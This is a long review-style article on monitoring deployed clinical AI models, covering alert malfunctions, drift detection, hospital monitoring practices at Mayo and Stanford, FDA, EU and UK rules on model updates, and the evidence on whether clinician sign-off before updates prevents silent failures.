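*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of records on 226 alert rules at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic's software. A reviewer flagged 21 rules with suspicious patterns. The team confirmed four as malfunctions and explained eight as legitimate changes, but could not classify the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

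Three of these failures involved alerts that stopped or nearly stopped appearing. One alert, meant to stop patients from leaving hospital without an influenza vaccination that a doctor had ordered, failed to appear for two winters because the analyst who had to switch it on by hand each season was on leave both times. Another stopped when the hospital closed the department it applied to in the software, and a third nearly stopped after routine maintenance of a drug list.

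The fourth malfunction at least doubled the number of alerts about heart disease medication, from roughly 200 a month, and nobody reported this either. An increase of 200 a month is only about seven a day, spread over many clinicians. Staff seem to reliably report a sudden, large increase in alerts but may overlook a smaller one.

Surveys make user reports look more effective than they are. Wright and colleagues asked members of a mailing list for chief medical information officers about malfunctions at their hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of them, while nine had found some through ongoing testing and six by reviewing performance reports. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) collected 68 cases from 14 American sites and also found that user reports were the main means of discovery.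 Both studies could include only malfunctions that someone had discovered, so if users mostly notice excess alerts, the figures will leave out many missing ones.

Statistical monitoring can find some of the faults that users miss. Kassakian and colleagues were able to apply control charts to 154 of their rules. The charts flagged 62, including 18 of the 19 that the reviewer had considered suspicious. They also flagged three of the four confirmed malfunctions. The team didn't investigate the 44 rules that only the charts had flagged, so the proportion of false alarms is unknown. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six statistical methods, including Bayesian change-point detection, all found known malfunctions in four decision support systems.

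Methods such as control charts need a period when the alert worked. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a duplicate-drug alert that ignored any pair given by different routes, so it gave no warning when a patient received one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection. If this setting was there from the start, it never caused a drop in the number of alerts, so a control chart would not have detected it. A test with an invented patient prescribed both drugs by those routes would have revealed the fault.

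### Twice-weekly checks at the Mayo Clinic

A rule that loses an input may stop producing alerts, but a risk model usually keeps producing scores, so someone has to check its inputs to notice the loss. The Mayo Clinic checks the inputs to Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day.

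In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe a team that monitors the model it built. Four members take month-long turns checking a set of charts every Monday, to catch problems from the weekend, and every Thursday, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. Some charts compare the last two weeks of risk scores and inputs with the training data, while others show missing values and the number of predictions each day. The team prioritizes inputs that are more important to the model. If nothing is wrong, a check takes five to ten minutes.

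The team noticed a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data, so the model no longer received some of the results. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the existing input. Retraining would have been the wrong response, because the model might have learned to rely less on a test that doctors were still ordering. The fault resembles the one that suppressed thyroid reminders in Boston for over three years. Faust and colleagues don't report how long the troponin fault lasted, but according to the error log, the team repaired it in July 2021, around the time they began to use the charts.

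Of the log's 14 entries, 13 concern more mundane problems with servers, databases or software connections. In January 2022, for example, a nightly database update ran late and caused errors in the morning's scores. Faust and colleagues compiled the log from emails and call it a convenience sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Still, a hospital that monitored only for statistical drift would ignore a common kind of failure.

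The charts don't compare predictions with outcomes, so they can't detect a change in P(Y|X) if the distribution of inputs stays the same. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but this required a separate data pipeline, and other work intervened. The outcome would also have been hard to interpret, because palliative care staff see the scores, and a high score may itself lead to a consultation that makes the prediction look correct.

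The checks take only 10 to 20 minutes a week for one model. For 50 models they would take between 8 and 17 hours a week, not counting time spent investigating problems. Faust and colleagues were working on automated monitoring, though they expect some human checking will still be necessary.

### Slow decline in four locked models

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during this time. The table compares the systems' performance at validation with their performance from the seventh month onwards.

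| System | Task | Typical wait for labels | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deterioration on wards | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| D | 30-day outcome from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

All four models' predictions became too extreme. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than discrimination. This fits systems A and B, whose AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. In system D, however, the early fall in AUROC was clearer than the fall in slope. AUROC and slope also have different scales, so a larger fall in one isn't necessarily more serious than a smaller fall in the other.

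Successful treatment of high-scoring patients may explain some of the apparent decline, since systems A and B, which had the largest falls in slope, prompt staff to act on high scores. But system A's outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so treatment can't have prevented a large share of events unless patients were also becoming sicker.

Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more inputs were missing and data arrived later. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. If this holds up, it is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, without waiting for labels. In systems A and B, the inputs most often missing included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results.

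The statistics behind this finding are less convincing. A system followed for 24 months provides only 24 monthly values, and with so few, a standardised coefficient close to zero would normally have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4. The paper reports about ±0.08 for demographics in system A. To be that precise, the regression would have to explain nearly all the variation in calibration or use time periods much shorter than a month. Missing data and calibration also both worsened gradually, so it is hard to tell which changed first. The paper hypothesised that the operational signals would "precede or co-evolve with" the decline, so a simultaneous change would also confirm the hypothesis, but it would give no early warning.

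The results are a plausible account of how locked models decline, but they come from one organisation. They can't show how often hospitals notice a decline, because Kopanitsa excluded any system that someone had retrained or adjusted during the study. Late labels are only part of the problem, since system A's labels arrived within three days and a monthly calibration check could have revealed its decline within the first six months.

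### How common monitoring is

The best-known figure, which Dolin and colleagues take from an earlier review, is that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a surveillance plan. This doesn't show what proportion of the tools in use are checked regularly, because a manufacturer may fail to carry out its plan, and a hospital may monitor a tool whose manufacturer has no plan.

Evidence about clinicians' part in monitoring is thinner. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's news item doesn't name the review, so the result is hard to check. The projects may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention. Even if none did, and the 12 were a random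 sample, as many as 22% of deployments could still have such oversight.

Many hospitals also lack good evidence of what a tool achieved when it worked. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A hospital can still monitor the accuracy of the other devices, but if nobody has measured how much a device helps patients, the hospital has no baseline for detecting when it stops helping.

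## What should happen between the alarm and a change to the model?

An alarm means only that a statistic has crossed a threshold. Before anyone changes the model, the hospital has to find out whether its data are correct, whether errors have really become more common, and why. Engineers, statisticians and clinicians can each answer part of this. *From Agents to Governance*, a paper on the AI skills clinicians need, describes a similar division of work, in which clinicians who lead AI oversight link the medical staff with the technical teams and leave the technical audits to others.

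Suppose the hypothetical ward's CUSUM raises an alarm 31 days after the error rate doubled from 10% to 20%. Nobody at the hospital yet knows when or why the rate rose.

### What the alarm should include

If the message says only "drift detected", the reviewer has to reconstruct everything else. A useful alarm on the ward would include:

- the model's name and version, and the date of its last update;
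- the evidence, here 22 errors among 108 patients against an expected 11;
- the dates when those patients were on the ward, about a month ago because labels take 30 days;
- the number of unnecessary flags and the number of missed deteriorations;
- the likely start of the change, which for CUSUM is the last time the statistic was at zero;
- how often the detector raises a false alarm;
- recent changes to the hospital's software, tests and procedures.

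*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists further signals, including IT tickets, near-miss reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the model. Overrides are available the same day, so they could show staff on the ward whether the problem from a month ago is still there.

### Checking the data, then the errors

An engineer should check the data feed first, because this takes only hours and a fault there would make the later steps pointless. This means checking whether every input is arriving, whether any codes have changed, and whether the label database contains as many deteriorations as the nursing records. At the Mayo Clinic, nearly all the logged errors were technical problems of this kind. If the engineer finds one, the hospital should repair the feed and leave the model alone.

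If the feed is sound, a statistician can test whether the error rate has risen. The 108 patients behind the alarm are poor evidence, because the detector selected them for having many errors. The next three days of labels, for 300 other patients, are better evidence. They should contain about 30 errors at the normal rate and 60 at the doubled rate. If 45 or more errors count as a failure, an unchanged model would fail about once in 250 times, and a model with a doubled error rate would pass about once in 100. In the earlier example, only 14% of alarms were real. If every harmful shift doubled the error rate, about 98% of the alarms confirmed by this second check would be real.

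Dolin and colleagues recommend separate hypothesis tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The check on the ward tests performance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives senior clinicians and safety teams the job of distinguishing random variation from drift. That seems a poor use of their time, because clinical experience doesn't help anyone judge whether 45 errors among 300 patients is unusual. But clinicians do have to decide whether the hospital can wait those three days, during which about 30 more extra errors will occur on the ward.

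### Finding the cause and the patients affected

Suppose the 300 new labels contain 58 errors. The statistician compares patients by age, sex, diagnosis and where they came from, and finds that most of the errors involve patients who came straight from surgery.

| Patients | Number | Unnecessary flags | Missed deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 225 | 17 | 4 |
| After surgery | 75 | 30 | 7 |

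Surgical cases make up a quarter of the patients but account for 37 of the 58 errors, when chance alone would give about 15. The model works as well as ever for the medical patients, but it misses a deterioration in 9% of the surgical patients, compared with 2% of the others.

The statistician can find this group but may not know why it is there. The nurse in charge knows that the hospital has closed its surgical ward and now sends those patients here, and can find out whether the closure is permanent. At 25 surgical patients a day, the hospital would need 40 days to see 1,000 of them and another 30 to get the last labels. If the surgical ward reopens in two months, a retrained model will be ready too late to be useful.

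A doctor should also read the charts of some flagged surgical patients who stayed well. The model may have been right about patients whom staff treated because of the flag, but it was wrong about those whose pulse was high only because they had just had an operation. No statistic on the ward distinguishes these cases, and the doctor may find some of them hard to classify.

The cause may also lie outside the model, for instance in a confusing interface, heavy workloads or poor user training. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026), a legal analysis, cites a study of problems reported to the FDA. Most of the problems were technical, but those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients.

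Comparing groups is harder without a baseline. Price cites another study of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third of the devices had reported performance by sex, and under a quarter by age. A hospital that buys a device without these figures should record its own results by group while the device is known to work.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits the ward |
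|---|---|
| Do nothing | The second check finds a normal number of errors, or the change is harmless |
| Warn users | The cause is unknown, or a better response will take time |
| Recalibrate | Predictions are too high or too low, but the ranking of patients is still right |
| Restrict | Most of the errors are in one identifiable group |
| Pause | Errors are widespread, and staff can find deteriorating patients another way |
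| Retrain | The change will last, and there are enough correct labels |
| Retire | No available version is better than working without the model |

Here the best immediate response is to use the model only for medical patients and return to ordinary observation rounds for surgical ones. Pausing it completely would take it away from the 75 patients a day for whom it still works. Ordinary rounds will also miss some deteriorations among the surgical patients, and the hospital should check how many.

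Somebody needs the authority to make this decision quickly. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a nonprofit that plans to track AI devices in hospitals, urges buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board that includes IT and quality leaders, and a fixed sequence of pausing, recalibrating and retiring. Pausing first makes sense when the cause is unknown, because it requires no diagnosis and is easy to reverse. On the ward, pausing would be excessive once the statistician had found the surgical patients.

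*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that the monitoring plan specify the thresholds, the responsible staff and the possible responses before anything goes wrong. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes, however, that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. As a minimum, it recommends a set schedule, specified measures and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep using a tool.

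### Testing, approving and watching the new version

If the closure is permanent, the restriction can stay in place while a data scientist retrains the model with surgical patients included. The first 1,000 surgical patients have labels by day 70, and the next 250, admitted over ten days, can serve as a test set by day 80. The release tests described earlier apply to the retrained model, with separate results for medical and surgical patients.

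Approval again needs more than one kind of knowledge. A statistician can judge whether the improvement is real. A clinician can judge whether fewer missed deteriorations justify more unnecessary flags, and an engineer can confirm that the new version runs on live data and that the hospital can restore the old one. One person's approval would be worth little unless that person had heard from all three.

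After release, somebody has to enter the new normal error rate and restart the CUSUM. The surgical patients need their own chart, which will detect changes more slowly because it covers only 25 patients a day. Outcomes for the new version won't arrive for a month, so until then staff can only watch the number of flags, the overrides and the model's inputs.

### Named owners at Stanford

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses to monitor its AI systems. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what they should do. The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact, and Stanford uses the results when deciding whether to update, modify or decommission a system.

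The owners in the table come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting. The summary is promotional, so its details are less reliable than the paper's.

| Type of monitoring | What it checks | Responsible staff |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the system runs and receives its data | Data and operations engineers |
| Performance | Whether its outputs are still accurate | Data scientists and informaticists |
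| Impact | Whether staff act on the outputs and anyone benefits | Business analysts and the system's business owner |

None of these jobs is specifically for a clinician, although an informaticist or a business owner may be one. On the ward, the data scientist would be responsible for the alarm but would still have to ask the nurse about the surgical patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), the hospital's senior executives sit on the governance committees rather than delegating the job. That should make it easier to pause a tool that a department wants to keep.

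One Stanford model identifies patients who may have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* explains that staff ask these patients about symptoms, report any to their primary care doctor, and refer them to a vascular clinic where appropriate. OwnYourAI reports that a review found process measures below the required thresholds. After Stanford changed the workflow, more of the patients were examined for the disease. Retraining the model wouldn't have solved this problem, which monitoring accuracy alone would have missed.

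The same summary mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retirement, apparently relative to expected performance. An upper limit is useful because a sudden improvement can mean that the model's predictions have started to influence the labels they are scored against. But how strict the band is depends heavily on the measure. For an expected error rate of 10%, the upper limit would be 12.5%, which is fairly strict. For an expected AUROC of 0.80, the lower limit would be 0.60, and a model that ranks patients that badly should have prompted action long before.

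Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for hospitals with limited resources. Their examples, all from one academic medical centre, show that named owners and planned responses are workable there, but don't show that these measures prevent harm.

### Flagging single scans to the radiologist

The Ensemble Monitoring Model, also from Stanford, sends its warnings to the clinician who is reading a scan. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor commercial products whose internal workings are inaccessible. Five other models with different architectures perform the same task as the product, and the level of agreement is the percentage of them that agree with it, so four out of five is 80%. Depending on that level, the radiologist's confidence in the product's answer may rise, fall or stay about the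 same, and the radiologist might take a closer look or ask for a second opinion.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,919 imaging studies with a product that detects bleeding in the brain. When the product reported a bleed, the warnings improved accuracy at every prevalence, and the benefit substantially outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly at high prevalence, but at low prevalence the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

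A made-up example shows why. Suppose that the product detects 90% of bleeds and wrongly reports one in 10% of other scans, and that the monitor flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 scans:

| Scans with a bleed | Product's answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Bleed | 49 | 1 |
| 2% | No bleed | 1 | 44 |
| 20% | Bleed | 40 | 9 |
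| 20% | No bleed | 10 | 36 |

When bleeds are rare, almost every "no bleed" answer is right, so nearly all the flags on those answers are false alarms. A radiologist would have to recheck 45 scans to find one missed bleed. Some hospitals might accept that, since a missed bleed can be fatal.

Four or five models worked best, and using more than about a quarter of the training data added little. The monitor tended to make mistakes on scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds. Its performance differed by sex, age and race, and each new use requires its own labelled data. Fang and colleagues report no trial in which radiologists worked with and without the warnings, and the benefit depends on how radiologists respond to them.

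Unlike the ward's alarm, which supports alarm review, this design supports case review. A radiologist who sees one extra flag a day has little reason to suspect a shift, so someone would have to count the flags across the department. A rise in that count would need the same investigation as any other alarm that doesn't use labels. Like other comparisons between models, this one could miss a change that misleads all six models, such as a new scanner.

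### American rules: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to change an authorised device significantly usually needs the FDA's permission first. A law of December 2022 created an exception for changes that follow a **predetermined change control plan** (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a guidance document for AI devices that FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

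- a description of each planned modification and the performance it should achieve;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against criteria fixed in advance, and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the tests limit the risks.

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law. The device then generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The manufacturer can still choose not to make a planned change.

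A plan can cover both manual changes and automatic ones, which the guidance also calls continuous learning. A change is manual if at least one step requires a human's input, action, review or decision. Price reports that the FDA has not yet authorised any AI system that can change its own parameters automatically.

Even a planned change has to go through the manufacturer's quality system, where regulations require design changes to be reviewed and approved. The approvers work for the manufacturer and needn't be clinicians. They presumably approve the procedure for automatic updates in advance, since nobody examines each new set of parameters. The guidance doesn't require a hospital to approve the update, but it recommends using the labelling to inform users of the plan, the changes made under it and the device's current performance.

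If the ward had bought its model, it could restrict or pause the model itself but would normally depend on the manufacturer to retrain it. If the device was authorised for all adult inpatients and the plan covered retraining on new groups, the manufacturer could add the surgical patients without a new application. If the device was authorised only for medical patients, adding surgical patients would change its intended use and fall outside any plan. Price gives the example of an AI system that helps clinicians assess skin lesions, where a plan could allow additional smartphone cameras but not a version for patients to use by themselves.

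The law also limits the gradual decline that successive acceptable updates can cause. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later application, that version can be used instead. Price describes "predicate creep", a problem much like bio-creep, among devices cleared this way. In one case, an AI system that found abnormalities in breast MRI scans served as the comparison for one that found them in brain CT scans.

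### Where a hospital can report a shift

The FDA's reporting system is poorly suited to reporting a shift. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, including deaths and serious injuries. Price points out that these are individual failures, while a decline in accuracy may show up only across many patients. On the ward, for example, a single unnecessary flag would not count as an adverse event.

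The reports that do arrive are not very informative. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of device reports. Price cites a study of AI devices in which 98% of the reports concerned five devices, and most described the problem only as a malfunction. Nearly a third of device reports arrive late, usually by more than half a year. Hospitals also have little incentive to improve reporting, because insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring and a hospital gains nothing directly by sharing its results.

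Planned changes don't solve this problem either. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* considers what happens when clinical use reveals a concern that the plan did not anticipate, and suggests measuring how long such a concern takes to reach someone who can respond. The FDA is still working on its approach. In autumn 2025 it asked for comments on how to detect drift and how to combine human and automated monitoring, and in August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring after release (FDA, 2026).

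### European rules: oversight of use

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight of use and approval of changes in separate articles. In the text adopted in 2024, four provisions are relevant to a high-risk system:

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.
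- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. If the system keeps learning, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs.
- **Article 43(4)** requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.
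- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to a documented plan.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people. But oversight under Article 14 concerns the system's operation and outputs, and none of these provisions requires a person to approve each predetermined update. In this respect, Article 43(4) works much like an American change control plan.

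An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device procedure, so the manufacturer doesn't need a separate assessment for them. The manufacturer can also combine the monitoring plans that the two laws require.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, changes to medical devices come under EU device law, which already requires manufacturers to monitor devices in use and notified bodies to assess substantial changes. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's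 annex, which would remove most of the Act's direct requirements for them.

### British rules

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use. Harvey adds that this shift will benefit patients only if regulators enforce monitoring and somebody pays for it.

Great Britain regulates AI devices mainly through its general medical device regulations, which since June 2025 have included stronger duties for manufacturers to collect and review data on devices in use. The British regulator, the MHRA, has also published guiding principles for change control plans with its American and Canadian counterparts, but the principles are not law. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the international forum of device regulators has finalised a document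 on how regulators can introduce such plans. For generative AI, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes the American and British frameworks as still in development.

In England, a separate NHS safety standard, DCB0160, involves a clinician more closely in the decision. It requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer and to manage the clinical risks of updates as well as of the first installation. Managing these risks takes more than comparing two models' error rates, and the standard doesn't require the clinician to have statistical training.

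### Where the rules require a person

| Situation | Must a person oversee use? | Who must approve the change? |
|---|---|---|
| US, change within an authorised plan | Only if the device's authorised use requires it | The manufacturer, through its quality system |
| US, significant change outside a plan | Only if the device's authorised use requires it | The FDA as well as the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, predetermined change to a learning system | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No new outside approval under the Act |
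| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | The notified body, for devices that need one |
| England, update to NHS software | Depends on the device and its risk assessment | The deploying organisation must assess the risk, with a clinical safety officer |

The rules may require neither oversight nor approval for some hospital models. The FDA regulates only software that counts as a medical device, and Price notes that this category is contested and excludes some AI now in use. A model that a hospital builds for its own wards may fall outside it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb argues that these should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

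Professional standards partly fill this gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a new certification that examines whether an organisation can monitor and evaluate its AI tools, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. Fang and colleagues propose that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the AI accreditation process it is developing. Without such a requirement, a hospital with a home-built model has to decide for itself who reviews the alarm and who may change the model.

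## Does clinician sign-off before adaptation prevent silent failure?

Sign-off can prevent some silent failures, but only those that a detector has flagged. Suppose a hospital's detectors catch 70% of harmful shifts, and reviewers recognise 80% of those as harmful. The hospital then corrects 56% of harmful shifts and leaves 44% uncorrected. Perfect reviewers would still leave 30% uncorrected, because they are not asked about shifts that raise no alarm. With detectors that catch 90%, the original reviewers would leave 28% uncorrected. These percentages are illustrative, and no hospital seems to have published its own models' detection rate or its reviewers' recognition rate.

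When a reviewer wrongly dismisses an alarm, the failure stays silent, and the hospital has a signed judgement that the model is fine. That judgement could make staff slower to believe the next warning.

Sign-off is also hard to combine with continuous learning. If the hypothetical ward's model adjusted itself after every label, someone would have to approve 100 changes a day. In practice, the hospital would have to release the adjustments in scheduled batches.

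### The cost of waiting

A clinician who must approve each update can stop a bad one, but the old model stays in use until the clinician decides. On the ward, where the doubled error rate causes ten extra errors a day, a 14-day wait results in about 140 extra errors.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many updates are bad and how long a bad one would last. Suppose a good update ends the ten extra errors a day, while a bad one adds another ten a day until an alarm 31 days later, for a total of 310. If approvers stop 80% of bad updates, they prevent an average of 248 errors per bad update proposed. Delaying a good update for approval allows 140 errors that it would have prevented. Approval then reduces errors overall only if more than 36% of proposed updates are bad. With a two-day wait, the break-even point falls to about 7%.

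Automatic release tests should keep the share of bad updates low, but they can't detect an update trained on faulty labels, and such an update may never trigger an alarm. Ten extra errors a day add up to 3,650 in a year, so even a 14-day wait for approval prevents more errors than it causes if about 5% of updates are trained on faulty labels and approvers stop 80% of those. The case for human approval is therefore strongest where the recorded outcomes might be wrong.

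These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out good updates that approvers reject by mistake. They apply to a ward that keeps using the old model for every patient. Waiting does less harm if the ward uses the model only for patients for whom it still works.

### Direct evidence on approved updates

No published trial, simulation or before-and-after study appears to have compared updating a clinical model with and without human approval. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used survival data from lung-transplant patients to compare five strategies, from never updating to refitting the whole model every time. One strategy used statistical tests to decide how much to change, but none involved a person. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in clinical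 use often lacked any strategy for updating, so there is also little practice to study.

The drawbacks of caution are better documented than its benefits. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a cautious automatic policy on 13 data streams. The policy retrained the model only if a detector had raised an alarm, enough labels had arrived and the model had measurably deteriorated. Otherwise, it issued an alert and kept the old model. A retrained model had to pass a two-stage trial before full release. If it failed, the policy restored the previous version.

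The researchers had predicted that this policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but the results did not support that prediction. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained readily did best, although the differences in rank weren't statistically significant. When the penalty for retraining once was the same as for one prediction error, removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. On a stream with corrupted inputs, where holding back should have helped most, the cautious policy also did worse than policies that simply retrained.

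The cautious policy did have some advantages. On the streams with known change points, it retrained before any real change had occurred only one-eighth to one-third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm. At higher retraining costs, it beat three simpler policies on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. But in the simulation, alerts incur a cost and no human responds to them. All errors also count equally, whereas on a ward a missed deterioration is usually worse than an unnecessary flag. The results show that gates can add substantial costs, but they can't show what a competent reviewer would add.

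### Evidence on alarm review

One experiment tested whether people can recognise a real alarm, although the setting was fraud detection and the reviewers were data scientists. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) describes a system that raises an alarm when the distribution of a model's scores changes, then lists the transactions that best explain the change. The researchers used over 20 million payments to prepare 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods. The reviewers did not know which were which.

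Reviewers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each report described a real alarm. They gave higher ratings to reports from actual alarms than to reports from quiet periods (p = 0.037). The difference became much clearer after they saw a plot comparing how far the signal fell when the system removed the suspicious transactions with how far it fell when the system removed random ones (p < 0.001). On one of the two datasets, reviewers could not reliably tell alarms from quiet periods without the plot. The researchers suspect that they set the threshold too low for that dataset and let in false alarms. Some reviewers also lacked the time to study the reports properly.

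Well-designed evidence therefore seems to help reviewers a lot. But the study had no independent record of which alarms were real, let alone which shifts had harmed the model, so we can't use it to replace the 80% assumed in the opening calculation with a measured value.

Sometimes a reviewer can rerun the model instead of relying on judgement. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an alarm at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation that uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. The team ran the model on past data at three-month intervals up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values. According to the paper, the same drift in a more important input could have changed the final score, which implies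 that this one did little harm. The comparison covered predictions rather than outcomes, but clinicians could not have worked out the drift's effect on those predictions from experience.

*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) proposes a larger role for experts, who would describe in advance the events likely to cause drift so that a system could match new data to them. The researchers had planned but not yet run an evaluation, which would include testing whether experts can describe such events in enough detail.

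Approval also covers only the changes that someone submits. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a cybersecurity tool whose improved models can't reach users without human approval. During baseline tests, an automatic file migration changed the weights of a model in use without any action by an operator. The researchers now require a record of the exact model behind every response. A hospital would need the same kind of record to know whether the version in use is the one it approved.

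### Adaptive radiotherapy

The clinical practice closest to approving each model update is online adaptive radiotherapy. Before a treatment session, staff scan the patient again because the tumour and nearby organs may have moved or changed shape. Software, which increasingly uses AI, redraws their outlines and calculates a new plan. A clinician approves the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. This process adapts the treatment rather than the model, so a mistake affects one patient. But like someone approving a model update, the clinician has limited time to judge a new version and can refuse it.

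*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow whose speed introduces new kinds of failure and strains the usual quality checks. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* examines a department that had used an AI-driven system for a year. The highest-ranked risk was that the usual physician would be unexpectedly absent and a colleague who knew the machine but not the details of the patient's case would have to take over. A model committee could have the same problem if the one person who understands a model is on leave.

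Radiotherapy researchers have also tested the approval step by planting errors in treatment plans, which hardly anyone seems to have done for model updates. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) did this with fully automated prostate plans in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. Five physicists each reviewed 20 patients' plans, five of which contained a wrong prescription or a non-standard safety margin around the target.

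*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another planted-error test, in which 45% of simulated errors went undetected in chart rounds, meetings where physicians review one another's plans. The time spent on a plan and when it came up in the meeting may have affected the result.

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* tested successive approval steps. Four of five radiation therapists caught every planted error in a set of CT scans. The fifth noticed the errors and described them aloud, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. The average detection rate was 87%. Physicists who approved outlines of organs and tumours did worse. The first found half the errors. After a software bug forced the researchers to restart with fewer patients, only one planted error remained, a scan with missing slices, and no physicist noticed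 it. The groups were very small, but the fifth therapist's mistake shows that sign-off can fail even when the reviewer notices the error.

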